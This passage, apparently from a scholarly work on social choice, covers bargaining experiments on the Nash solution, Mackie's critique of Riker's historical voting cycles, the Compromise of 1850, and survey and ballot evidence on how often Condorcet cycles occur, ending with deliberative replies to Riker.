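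These results leave it unclear whether the pairs who knew only their own prizes were following Nash's axioms or just splitting the visible quantity in half. Roth and Malouf designed a second experiment to find out. Pairs of students from an introductory business course divided chips, and in some games player 1 had to give up two chips for player 2 to gain one, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Under the Nash solution, player 1 gets 37.5 more chips than player 2. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, the average difference was between 2 and 7 chips. When both knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, most agreements fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

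The pairs therefore seem to have equalised whatever they could compare, which fits the egalitarian solution better than the Nash solution. But they did not insist on equality when it would have reduced one player's share without raising the other's. In one lottery game, player 1 could have at most 60 tickets and player 2 at most 30, with no trade-off between them. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

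*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews further experiments that narrowed down the kind of knowledge that matters. One, published in 1981, stated the prizes in chips and told players how many chips the opponent's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. The players divided the tickets about equally, as if they knew nothing about the other prize. Information about the prizes changed the agreements when it was given in dollars, but not when equivalent information was given in an artificial currency.

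Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, gave one player a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied who knew both amounts. The agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both amounts. This makes sense if that player is the one who can use the difference to argue for a larger share.

None of this information enters Nash's formula, because it does not change the feasible set, the disagreement point or the players' utilities. A mediator could therefore steer a negotiation by deciding who learns what, just as a chairman can steer a vote by deciding the order of the questions. An arbitrator who applies the formula mechanically could not be steered in this way, but would often impose an outcome that the parties would not have chosen.

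### Expectations that sustain themselves

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that information works by changing what bargainers expect of each other. They imagined a man who has bargained many times against opponents secretly instructed to let him have 80 per cent of the money. His next opponent has no such instructions but knows his record. If both must write down a demand, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing, the opponent takes a risk by asking for more than 20 per cent. The man's expectation of 80 per cent is then correct. In their experiment, they manipulated participants' expectations and found that several sets of expectations could sustain themselves, each with different payoffs.

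So two pairs with the same preferences, options and disagreement point can reach different agreements because their histories differ. Riker complained that identical preferences can produce different results under voting, and the same happens here in bargaining. But the effect has limits. In *Focal points and bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) conditioned participants to use one of four bargaining solutions, then had them play a simple game of Nash's over an extended period. In the long run, the median participant behaved as if maximising earnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. According to Moore and colleagues, it was harder to push participants towards the solution with the largest total than towards the others. A convention seems to last only if nobody can do much better by abandoning it.

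Choosing among three fixed options is closer to the choice among A, B and C than dividing money is. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *What Price Compromise?*, gave pairs two options that each favoured one player and a third that looked like a reasonable compromise. Nash's axioms rule out the compromise, but pairs often chose it.

### When bargainers fail to agree

All thirty of Nydegger and Owen's pairs reached agreement. In Roth and Malouf's experiment with chips, 7 of 184 games (4 per cent) ended without agreement, and 164 of the 177 agreements were efficient. But in one lottery game with a limit on player 2's share, 4 of 19 pairs did not agree. In other experiments by Roth and his colleagues, where the same chips or tickets were worth different amounts to the two players, between 10 and 20 per cent of games failed, although in theory none should have. Most agreements came just before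 the deadline.

In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, disagreements were more frequent when players were unsure whether their opponent knew both prizes, which may help explain why disagreements occur. A player who asks for more tickets because her prize is smaller needs her opponent to accept that she knows it is smaller. If the two sides have different ideas of what is fair, both can hold out for too long.

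Later tests of the axioms have supported efficiency and symmetry and have again rejected independence of scale. They have also found that in very unequal situations, many pairs split the money equally even though one of them would have earned more by refusing to agree. The option to refuse therefore doesn't always guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than with no agreement, which is the main attraction of bargaining.

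### Judging a compromise from outside

Participants in these experiments bargained for themselves, but the American adults who preferred the largest product of gains in the study by Moore and colleagues were judging health proposals for other people. The proposals offered cheaper medical visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In the main set of scenarios, every gain was 1, 51 or 101 units. The proposal with the largest product of gains differs from the one with the largest sum in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios of this kind, and Moore and colleagues drew their test cases from those.

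Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the largest area marked the largest sum, a three-dimensional chart in which the largest volume marked the largest product, or both. Each version had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to the test cases. With numbers alone, 54 per cent of answers matched the product and 17 per cent the sum, where guessing would give 33 per cent for each. With charts, between 67 and 76 per cent matched the product. Participants favoured the product even when the only chart they saw was the bar chart, which should have drawn them towards the sum.

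The results from the numbers-only version may be less reliable. In control scenarios where product and sum favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of answers picked it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent in the versions with charts. Many participants apparently found three columns of figures hard to weigh.

The main scenarios also cannot distinguish the product from the egalitarian solution, because with gains of 1, 51 and 101 a proposal whose smallest gain is 51 always has a larger product than one whose smallest gain is 1. Moore and colleagues report a separate comparison in which participants strongly preferred the product to the rule of maximising the smallest gain. In experiments where people bargained for their own money, the results instead favoured equal gains, which may be because advising others is a different task from bargaining for oneself.

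Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main control scenarios, where the two methods agreed, it chose the answer both gave more often than chance only when the prompt described how to compute the product, so something other than either formula was guiding many of its choices. It did better on scenarios with randomly drawn numbers. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. All of these models are several generations old.

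The choice between sum and product may matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both methods to three existing collections of judgements, including one of moral dilemmas and one about whom a self-driving car should spare. The two methods gave different answers in about 1.5, 1 and 0.7 per cent of cases.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

Both procedures gave fairly predictable results, but the results depended on different things. Committee decisions depended on whether there was an option that no other could beat, on the agenda, on the stakes and on how often members had met. Bargains depended on what each side could see of the other's gains and what it expected the other to accept. Participants who had earned their bargaining positions in a task beforehand were also less likely to divide the gains equally and more likely to settle on the Nash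 solution or proportional shares.

If the utilities in the running example were thousands of dollars that all three groups could see, these findings would suggest that the groups would negotiate C, where the gains are 6, 8 and 8. If they voted on an agenda instead, the result would probably depend on who set the agenda. But utilities are not dollars, and the bargaining results come from settings where a common currency made gains easy to compare. Roth and Malouf's participants behaved quite differently when they could not see each other's money. Groups arguing over a safety rule have no such currency, so the tendency towards equal gains may give them little guidance.

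The groups in these experiments were also small. Most of the bargaining was between two people, and few of the experiments on Nash's axioms tested three-way bargaining, which the three groups would have to do. In a committee of five, unlike in a referendum, one vote often decides the outcome and members can watch each other. Findings that committee decisions seldom wander, or that an agenda can steer them, are therefore weak evidence about electorates.

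Paying people for outcomes also fixes their preferences in advance. Fiorina and Plott noted that their committees were making decisions, not solving a problem together. Voters may change their minds as they discuss a real policy, and deliberative polls try to measure those changes. If citizens are trying to judge what would serve the common interest, as Rousseau thought, experiments that assign people their preferences cannot test whether a majority would judge well.

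Most of the experiments lasted only minutes. Roth and Malouf gave pairs twelve minutes to divide chips worth a dollar or two, and nobody had to enforce an agreement or live with it afterwards. Sauermann's committees departed from the classic result once they met repeatedly, so single meetings may be a poor guide to groups that go on deciding together. Repetition may affect bargaining just as much, since the other side will remember if a party gives way once.

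## Riker's historical cases and Mackie's re-examination

Riker wanted to show that cycles and manipulation had shaped decisions with higher stakes than those in laboratory experiments, where participants choose points on a board for a few dollars. The theorems prove only that cycles and manipulation are possible, so he searched the historical record, much of it from the United States Congress, and reported a series of cycles and successful manipulations. Some of these, as Dowding explains, involved what Riker called heresthetic, in which a clever politician raises a new issue that splits the winning coalition and makes room for another. His most ambitious claim was that this kind of manipulation brought about the American Civil War.

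Mackie re-examined every serious case of cycling or instability that he could find in the literature, including Riker's. He concluded that almost every claim was mistaken and that none gave a reason to worry about democracy.

### Inferring what voters hid

Mackie also objects to Riker's method in general. To show that a vote produced the wrong result, Riker has to know what the voters really wanted, but his case against populism assumes that observers usually can't learn this. In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a chapter of his book, Mackie writes that the case depends on this assumption at every point, and that most commentators have missed how central it is.

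The objection also applies to the manipulators. Dowding reports Mackie's point that nobody can use the agenda to steer a vote without a good idea of how preferences are distributed. If a committee chairman can find that out, it is hard to see why historians and the public never could.

Riker wrote that we *usually* never know for sure when a result is an artifact of the method, so he can consistently cite a few cases that letters, speeches or later votes have exposed. But the better the evidence in an exposed case, the more it suggests that a patient observer can find out what voters wanted. Riker could reply that many more cases remain hidden, but he would need some other reason to think so.

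### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the House of Representatives considered a bill to fund school construction. The House added the Powell amendment, named after Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, to forbid the segregation of white and black students in areas that received the money. The amended bill then failed. In Riker's view, a majority wanted school aid, and the amendment thwarted that majority.

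Riker first proposed that either the majorities cycled or opponents of school aid voted strategically for an amendment they disliked in order to defeat the bill. The table shows both explanations in simplified form, with three blocs, any two of which make a majority.

| Bloc | Ranking if there was a cycle | Ranking if there was strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| For aid and for desegregation | Amended bill, original bill, no bill | The same |
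| For aid, against desegregation | Original bill, no bill, amended bill | The same |
| Against aid | No bill, amended bill, original bill | No bill, original bill, amended bill |

In the first column, the amended bill beats the original, the original beats no bill, and no bill beats the amended one. In the second, the original bill beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it loses only because the opponents of aid vote for the amendment against their real preference. The two explanations differ only in how the opponents of aid ranked two bills they did not want, and both fit the same votes in the House. The House never voted on the original bill against no bill, because the amended bill had already replaced it. So the votes are also consistent with the original bill lacking a majority, in which case it would have failed even without the amendment.

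Any such account has to explain why the first bloc let the amendment defeat the bill. Its members could have voted against the amendment, although they agreed with it, and then passed the original bill. Mackie (2003, chapter *Assuming irrational actors*) reports that Riker's second version drops the cycle, revises his estimates of how many members held each ranking, and answers that these legislators were bound by the irrational preferences of their constituents. A member who voted against desegregation for tactical reasons would have had to explain the vote to those constituents.

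The House voted on the same issues again in 1957. Mackie found that the legislators who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did vote strategically this time, and he thinks this destroys Riker's second version. This is good evidence because the constituents were largely the same people. Riker's side could reply that members faced re-election in 1956 but not in 1957, so the pressure from constituents may have eased. It could also reply that members may have learned from seeing what the amendment did to the bill, since Eckel and Holt's laboratory committees voted strategically only after meeting repeatedly over the same decision. On either reply, though, the manipulation would have stopped working after one use.

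Even if Mackie is right about this case, other bills may have fallen to "killer amendments", which turn a bill with majority support into one that fails. In theory such amendments should never succeed, because legislators can vote them down. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (*Journal of Politics*, 2003) examines the practical political limits on doing so and adds two cases from the period after the Civil War. Riker's idea that voters constrain how their representatives can vote therefore has some support beyond the Powell case.

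Riker told a similar story about Senator Chauncey Depew of New York, who in 1902 tried to add federal control over elections to a proposed constitutional amendment that would let voters choose senators directly. Southern senators would not accept such control. Mackie discusses this case alongside the Powell amendment, under the heading "Assuming irrational actors", and it has the same weak point. Senators who wanted direct elections could see the trap and could have avoided it by voting against Depew's addition.

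### The Wilmot Proviso

In August 1846, during the Mexican-American War, President James Polk asked Congress for an emergency appropriation, in effect to start acquiring the northern half of Mexico. David Wilmot, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, moved to ban slavery in any land acquired. Congress could now choose the appropriation with the ban, the appropriation without it, or no appropriation.

The House split by region. According to an account that Dickinson College reproduces, northern Whigs unanimously supported the proviso, and only four northern Democrats failed to support it. Only two southern members, both Whigs, did not vote against it. Riker claimed that the House's preferences among the three options formed a cycle, and that the least-desired option, no appropriation, at first prevailed.

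A majority had preferred the appropriation with the ban to the appropriation without it. For there to be a cycle, a second majority must have preferred the plain appropriation to nothing, and a third must have preferred nothing to the appropriation with the ban. It is easy to believe the second majority existed, because Polk's fellow Democrats in both regions had reason to want the land. The third would have had to unite southerners who could not tolerate the ban with northern Whigs who disliked the war. Mackie (2003), in *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, argues that Riker found his cycle by misreading a vote in the congressional record, and that there is no cycle once the vote is read correctly. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*, the House passed the bill with the ban included. This fits Mackie's reading, because a majority that preferred nothing would be expected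 to defeat the bill. A defender of the cycle would have to say that some members voted for passage insincerely.

The outcome said to be least desired has a more ordinary explanation. The Senate took up the bill the day after the House passed it. Someone tried to save the ban by delaying the vote until the end of the day, but the plan backfired and the Senate never voted. Mackie attributes the failure to such "mischiefs and blunders", not to any deep instability in what members wanted. The outcome did not last either. In February 1847 Polk asked again for the appropriation, the House again passed the proviso, and the Senate passed the appropriation without it. Under heavy pressure from the administration, enough northern Democrats changed their votes for the House to accept the Senate's version.

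Mackie seems to have the stronger argument, but it gives populists little comfort. The House twice voted for the ban, but it failed because the two chambers represented people differently and disagreed, and because the president pressured the members who could be swayed, rather than because of a cycle.

### The presidential election of 1860

Mackie says that Riker's closing argument against populism relies crucially on the election of 1860. Abraham Lincoln ran for the Republicans. The Democrats had split between Stephen Douglas, who proposed that each territory settle slavery by a local vote, and John Breckinridge, who led a pro-slavery faction. John Bell ran for the Constitutional Union party, which said as little about slavery as it could. Lincoln won 39.8 per cent of the popular vote and 180 of the 303 electoral votes. Douglas came second in the popular vote with 29.4 per cent but won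 only 12 electoral votes.

Working out who would have won under other methods requires knowing voters' second and third choices, which nobody recorded. There were few opinion polls, the parties printed their own ballots, and no candidate had a slate of electors in every state. Riker estimated the rankings himself. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, wrote to 100 historians for their estimates and averaged the 13 complete answers. The table gives both sets of second choices, as percentages of all voters.

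| First choice | Second choice | Riker | Average of 13 historians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | Douglas | 9.6 | 21.2 |
| Lincoln | Bell | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| Douglas | Lincoln | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Douglas | Breckinridge | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Douglas | Bell | 6.8 | 16.1 |
| Breckinridge | Douglas | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Breckinridge | Bell | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Bell | Lincoln | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Bell | Douglas | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Bell | Breckinridge | 3.8 | 2.6 |

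Riker's figures produce a majority cycle, in which Douglas beats Lincoln by 54 to 46, Lincoln beats Bell by 54 to 46, and Bell beats Douglas by 52 to 48. On the historians' figures, Douglas beats each of the others. Most of the difference comes from estimates of how Lincoln's supporters ranked Bell and Douglas. Riker thought that about three quarters of them preferred Bell, while the historians estimated, on average, that slightly more than half preferred Douglas. Even on Riker's figures, the cycle would have disappeared if 5 in every 100 of Lincoln's supporters had ranked Douglas second instead of Bell, because Douglas would have beaten Bell.

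Mackie (2003), in *Antebellum politics concluded*, reports the winners under his own reading of the voters' preferences. The next table compares the three.

| Method | Riker's estimate | Historians' average | Mackie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Lincoln | Lincoln | Lincoln |
| Runoff between the top two | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |
| Head-to-head majorities | Cycle | Douglas | Douglas |
| Borda count | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |
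| Two votes per person | Bell | Douglas | Douglas |
| One vote against the worst candidate | Douglas | Douglas | Douglas |

Riker used the election to argue that the winner depends on the method as much as on the voters. The table supports him on plurality rule, but the other methods differ only slightly from one another, and only on Riker's own estimate. Mackie attributes Lincoln's victory to the rule in use. With four serious candidates, the plurality vote took no account of how many voters preferred Douglas to Lincoln, and the electoral college then magnified Lincoln's lead. Mackie adds that defenders of democracy need not defend a presidential election system that its designers intended to restrain majorities.

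On this account, the voters of 1860 did have a collective preference, but one of the most important elections in American history did not follow it. That is a problem for anyone who thinks voting results should be law because they express the popular will. The evidence that voters collectively preferred Douglas is only moderately good, since it consists of scholars' guesses made generations later. Tabarrok and Spector also caution that under another voting system the parties would have behaved differently, and the Republicans might not have nominated Lincoln.

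### What a dozen cases can establish

Dowding defends Riker's theory but thinks the work on the cases is the finest part of Mackie's book. He reports the critics' complaint that Riker's school has surveyed nearly 3,000 years of politics and produced only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation. He accepts that Mackie's strongest argument is that such manipulation is not ubiquitous.

Dowding's main criticism of Mackie's case work is that it omits the flying club that Levine and Plott steered towards the fleet they wanted. Mackie leaves the example out because he finds it distasteful, which Dowding calls no reason at all. The omission matters because the evidence is better than in any of Riker's cases. Levine and Plott published an account of what they did, so nobody has to infer a motive from a roll call. Dowding concludes that manipulation works when one side knows much more than the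 other. This is compatible with Mackie's view that professional politicians are too canny to be manipulated, but it suggests that people drawn into an unfamiliar decision can be.

Dowding also argues that refuting the cases doesn't restore the popular will. People vote strategically whenever they choose the best available candidate, because the person they would most like to see in office is seldom on the ballot. Votes therefore never reveal anyone's complete ranking of all the ways society could be. This is true, but it sets a very high standard. A group choosing among rules A, B and C needs to know how its members rank those three, not every rule anyone might imagine.

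Other scholars have criticised Mackie's work or Riker's. Melvin Hinich, reviewing Mackie's book in 2005, complained of an "excessively argumentative" reading of work in social choice theory. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard thinks that voting paradoxes are real and important, but in *Trump, Condorcet and Borda* (2016) he concedes that most of Riker's historical examples rested on hypotheses about people's preferences rather than hard data. He attributes this to how rarely observers have detailed information about how decision-makers rank all the options.

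A case study can test whether a particular claim has evidence behind it, as Mackie did when he checked the vote on the Wilmot Proviso against the record, but it cannot show how common cycles are. Riker chose episodes because they looked suspicious, so they would not be a fair sample of political decisions even if he had been right about all of them. Mackie's refutations also cannot show that Riker missed no cycles, because a cycle can easily go unnoticed when one pair of options never comes to a vote.

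### A settlement by negotiation

People who argue for bargaining assume that a negotiated settlement is better evidence of what the parties wanted than a vote is. The Compromise of 1850 is a natural test, because it dealt with whether to allow slavery in the land taken from Mexico, a question the Wilmot Proviso had left open. In January 1850 Senator Henry Clay of Kentucky proposed measures with something for each side. For example, California would enter the Union as a free state, and the South would get a stronger law for the return of people who had escaped slavery.

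Clay had first planned to present the measures separately. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Compromise of 1850*, he combined them into a single bill only to counter President Zachary Taylor's veto threat. The bill failed in the Senate that July. According to American Heritage, it failed because senators could not support one part while opposing another. Divine (2007), in *The American Story*, adds that few politicians from either region would go on record for the main concessions to the other. Taylor had died by the time the bill failed, and his successor, Millard Fillmore, favoured the compromise. Stephen Douglas then took the measures through Congress one at a time, and they passed.

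Clay had seen this method work thirty years earlier. DeWitt and Schwartz, in *Congress, Constituents, and Compromise in Antebellum America*, describe how the House handled the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which admitted Missouri as a slave state and banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of a fixed line. When the Senate attached both parts to a bill on Maine, the House struck out the Missouri provisions by 97 to 76 and the slavery ban by 160 to 14. Clay, then Speaker, arranged separate votes on the two parts. Only 53 members voted for both. The other 126 each voted for one and against the other, but the 53 formed a majority with each side in turn, so the House passed a package that most of its members did not support as a whole.

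DeWitt and Schwartz distinguish compromise as a process, in which each side supports the other's position, from compromise as a product, a law with something in it for both. In 1820 Congress passed such a law without each side supporting the other's position. Reason's *Henry Clay's Deal That Was No Deal* (2026) likewise argues that the settlement of 1850 was not a compromise.

The votes on these packages are as hard to interpret as the votes on the Powell amendment. Louis McLane of Delaware told the House in 1820 that he was anxious to see a compromise, but that he would vote against the joined bills if he had to vote on them. Anyone with only the roll call would count him as an opponent of the settlement. Members also disagreed about what the text meant, with southern senators reading the ban north of the line as applying only until a territory became a state and northerners reading it as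 permanent. DeWitt and Schwartz add that nobody knows whether the voters who punished compromisers at the next election objected to the outcome or only to their representatives' part in it.

The outcome also depended on procedure. In 1850 the measures failed as a package but passed separately, though the change of president helped too. Whoever decided how to divide the question therefore had much of the power that Riker attributed to agenda setters.

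A defender of bargaining can fairly reply that neither episode was a bargain, since the two sides never agreed to the whole package. If unanimity had been required, Congress would probably have enacted nothing in 1850. Fourteen of the fifteen northern state legislatures had instructed their representatives to prohibit slavery in the new territories, which left those representatives nothing to trade. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no vote and no seat in the negotiations, and the new fugitive slave law made their position worse.

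Even if the North and South had really agreed in 1850, the terms would have been hard to read as what each side wanted. Dowding gives the example of a seller who asks £320,000 for a house but would take £280,000, and a buyer who offers £260,000 but would pay £300,000. They settle on £290,000. Both have misrepresented their limits, and the price shows only what each was prepared to accept under the circumstances. In 1850 the circumstances included a threat of secession. In a speech that year, Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina warned that the South would leave the Union if northern agitation against slavery did not stop. Any agreement would have reflected the North's fear of secession as well as what either side thought was right.

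## How often majorities cycle in ballots and surveys, and what deliberation changes

Historical cases cannot show how common majority cycles are. To find out, researchers need many elections, chosen without regard to whether anything looked wrong, and data on how voters ranked all the options. Because an ordinary ballot records a single choice, most estimates long came from computer simulations or from votes in universities and professional associations. According to Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), Adrian van Deemen's 2014 review of the research found the question far from settled, largely because reliable data were scarce.

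More data are now available from surveys in which voters score every major party and from public elections in which voters rank the candidates.

### Surveys after national elections

Barbaro and Kurella used surveys that followed 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 1,700 respondents per election scored up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the scores into rankings, treating equal scores as indifference and putting unscored parties last. They then worked out who would have won every head-to-head contest.

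Every parliamentary election had a Condorcet winner. Among the presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle. To check whether chance in the sampling had hidden or created cycles, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's own respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the new samples contained a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, 74 per cent of the new samples gave a consistent ranking. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from all 10,000 Peruvian samples. The same correction made cycles appear in about 11 per cent of the samples for Croatia's 2007 election, the only election where it had that effect.

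Cycles were also rare below the top of the ranking. Majorities cycled in only five of the 8,099 possible groups of three parties or candidates.

Some of the majorities were narrow, but that did not necessarily make cycles likely. In the Dutch survey of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. If both results had gone the other way while D66 still beat GroenLinks, the three would have cycled. Sixteen extra respondents could have reversed both results, provided that all of them ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5 per cent of respondents held that ranking, because D66 lies between the other two parties and few people put the middle party last.

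Respondents commonly gave a party lower scores the further it was from them on a left-right scale. But Barbaro and Kurella estimated that describing voters' scores took two underlying dimensions in 34 per cent of elections and three in another 49 per cent. McKelvey's theorem makes cycles almost unavoidable when there is more than one dimension, but it applies when every point in the space is an option, whereas voters in an election choose among a handful of parties.

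A large electorate also tends to make cycles less likely. Suppose each voter has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B. A then wins about 58 per cent of contests with 101 voters and about 98 per cent with 10,001. In a large electorate, even slight tendencies in opinion therefore decide the head-to-head results, and these tendencies usually form a consistent ranking. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) calls the prediction of frequent cycles a "knife-edge" result because it requires every ranking to be equally likely. Some uneven distributions still produce cycles, such as one concentrated on the rankings of the three groups choosing among A, B and C, but List thinks these are more contrived than the ones that prevent cycles.

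Cycles among the parties in national elections appear to be very rare, though the survey evidence has limits. Barbaro and Kurella had to infer rankings from scores that respondents gave after the election, when some may have come to like the winner more. Their dataset also omits Denmark's 1994 election and the American presidential election of 2016, where earlier researchers found signs of a cycle.

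### Ranked ballots and small polls

With ranked ballots, voters' rankings don't have to be inferred from scores. Todd and Volić (2026) collected thousands of them in *BallotRank* to test a new method of choosing winners. The table shows how many of the elections had a Condorcet winner.

| Data | Elections or polls | Average number of voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
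| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 33 (in polls with a Condorcet winner) | 73.6% |

The American figure includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Some elections are also poor tests for cycles, because a candidate whom more than half of voters rank first beats everyone else head to head. But *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) cites an earlier study of 147 American elections without such a majority, and only one of them lacked a Condorcet winner.

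In both American exceptions, at least one margin in the cycle was narrow. In a 2022 election for a school board seat in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson took the seat. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters, one of the three margins was only 15 votes, so eight voters could have ended the cycle by switching their ranking of two candidates.

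At most 26.4 per cent of the online polls had a cycle at the top. That is the share of polls with no Condorcet winner, and it seems to support Riker, but a tie can also leave a poll without a winner. If two of four friends choosing a restaurant rank X first and Y second, and the other two rank Y first and X second, then X and Y tie and neither beats every other option. Ties are frequent in small groups. Ten people who each toss a coin to choose between two options will tie about 25 per cent of the time, but a thousand people will tie only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

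Small groups also produce more real cycles, because a few unusual rankings can reverse a result. Cycles are also more likely when there are more choices. The online polls that had a Condorcet winner offered nine choices on average. With nine choices, the winner has to beat eight others, and 84 groups of three could cycle. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports separate figures from Andrew Myers, who runs the online service. Among its non-political polls, 83 per cent of those with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300.

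A referendum on AI rules would have as many voters as a national election. A committee of a dozen company and government representatives would be closer in size to an online poll, and if its members voted in three solid blocs, it would be as prone to cycles as the three groups are. The evidence that cycles are rare is therefore much more reassuring about mass votes than about small bodies, where people are also most likely to bargain.

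### When the majority's choice loses

Ranked ballots also support Riker's complaint that different voting methods can pick different winners from the same preferences. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten each of his rivals head to head. Bob Kiss won under the city's runoff method, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes. Kurt Wright would have won under plurality rule.

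In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich beat both rivals in head-to-head comparisons of the ballots, Sarah Palin by 101,229 to 63,621 and Mary Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558. But he had the fewest first choices, so the runoff method eliminated him and elected Peltola. Graham-Squire and McCune calculate that 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich by ranking him first, which would have given them their second choice instead of their last. They seldom found such problems in the 182 American elections they studied.

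The national surveys suggest that ordinary election rules fairly often fail to put the majority's choice first. In parliamentary elections, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in 61 per cent of cases under proportional representation, 68 per cent under plurality rules and 82 per cent under mixed systems. In presidential elections, the Condorcet winner came first in 79 per cent of cases. In the most extreme case, Mexico's presidential election of 2000, the winner, Vicente Fox, would have lost to every other candidate head to head, according to the survey, and the Condorcet winner, Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas Solórzano, came third.

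Methods that use whole rankings rarely disagree with one another. Barbaro and Kurella found that 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. This gives a populist a reply to Riker, at least where voters choose among parties or candidates. Majorities nearly always have a consistent ranking, and two quite different methods usually agree on what comes first, so the populist can blame plurality rule and similar methods and propose a better ballot. In the remaining cases, the reply doesn't help people who would accept the Borda count but not majority comparison, or the reverse.

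### Policies made of several parts

Candidates and parties offer voters a few packages of policies. A rule for AI systems has many parts that people can combine in different ways, and a cycle among combinations that nobody put on a ballot would not appear in these data.

Suppose the three groups consider two new provisions. Provision X would let AI systems place orders without approval. Group 1 would gain 5 from it, and the other two groups would lose 2 each. Provision Y would let the systems publish text without approval. Group 2 would gain 5 from it, and the other two groups would lose 2 each.

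| Package | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither provision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| Y only | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | −4 |

A survey that asked about X and Y separately would find two of the three groups against each. But groups 1 and 2 prefer both provisions to neither, groups 1 and 3 prefer X alone to both, and groups 2 and 3 prefer neither to X alone. So majority preference cycles among the packages, although opinion on each provision is clear. If the decision required unanimity, the groups would adopt neither provision unless groups 1 and 2 could pay group 3 to accept both. There is room for such a deal because groups 1 and 2 together gain 6 from the package and group 3 loses 4.

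There is less evidence on how often majorities cycle over policies than over candidates. The best evidence on policies comes from an experiment that tested whether discussion makes preferences less likely to cycle, rather than how often they do.

### Deliberation as a reply to Riker

Mackie sorts democratic theorists' answers to Riker by their view of the mathematics. Pluralists argued that frequent cycling is good for democracy, and cycles can be seen as protecting minorities, since no majority is then secure. Others defended voting as a way to approximate an independent standard of justice, or thought social choice theory irrelevant. Deliberative democrats took the problem of cycling seriously and argued that people can reduce it by discussing the options before they vote.

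The political theorist David Miller (1992) claimed that discussion tends to make preferences single-peaked. In 2003, John Dryzek and List broadened this into a general reply, arguing that deliberation can help create the conditions under which voting produces meaningful results. Deliberation here means balanced and civil discussion of the options and the reasons for preferring them. It comes before the vote and doesn't replace it.

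Of Arrow's conditions, deliberation most directly affects unrestricted domain. If discussion makes preferences single-peaked, the combinations of rankings that make majorities cycle no longer arise, and by Black's result majority rule satisfies all the other conditions.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem also no longer applies, because nobody has a reason to lie when preferences are single-peaked and the median favourite wins. Discussion might discourage lying more directly, because a person who has publicly defended B for a day would have to explain a vote for C. A secret ballot would weaken that pressure.

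Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to deal with. Discussion could help voters settle on the common standards they need if they grade the options instead of ranking them. It could also lead people to break independence for good reasons, and List uses a theorem to explain why. He treats a discussion as a function that turns everyone's initial rankings into new ones. The function must accept any combination of rankings, return proper rankings, and leave a unanimous group unanimous. People's views after the discussion must depend at least sometimes on their views before it, and their later views of any two options may depend only on what the group thought of those two options beforehand. With three or more options, a function can meet all these requirements only if nobody ever changes their mind.

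List thinks the last requirement is too strict, because learning about C may legitimately change how someone compares A with B. But without it, a participant may be able to influence the others' views of A and B by misrepresenting her view of C.

The social ordering condition requires a complete ranking of the options, which a group does not need if it only has to adopt one of them. Barbaro and Kurella found four elections in which some parties cycled below a Condorcet winner, and the cycles would not have prevented anyone from identifying the winner. The remaining conditions, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship, pose no obstacle that deliberation would need to remove.

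In a 2004 comment on Dryzek and List, Jonathan Aldred shared their aim of reconciling social choice theory with deliberative democracy but disputed their use of the unrestricted domain and independence conditions. Dryzek and List acknowledged in their reply that their account of independence had been ambiguous.

### Discussion before a unanimous decision

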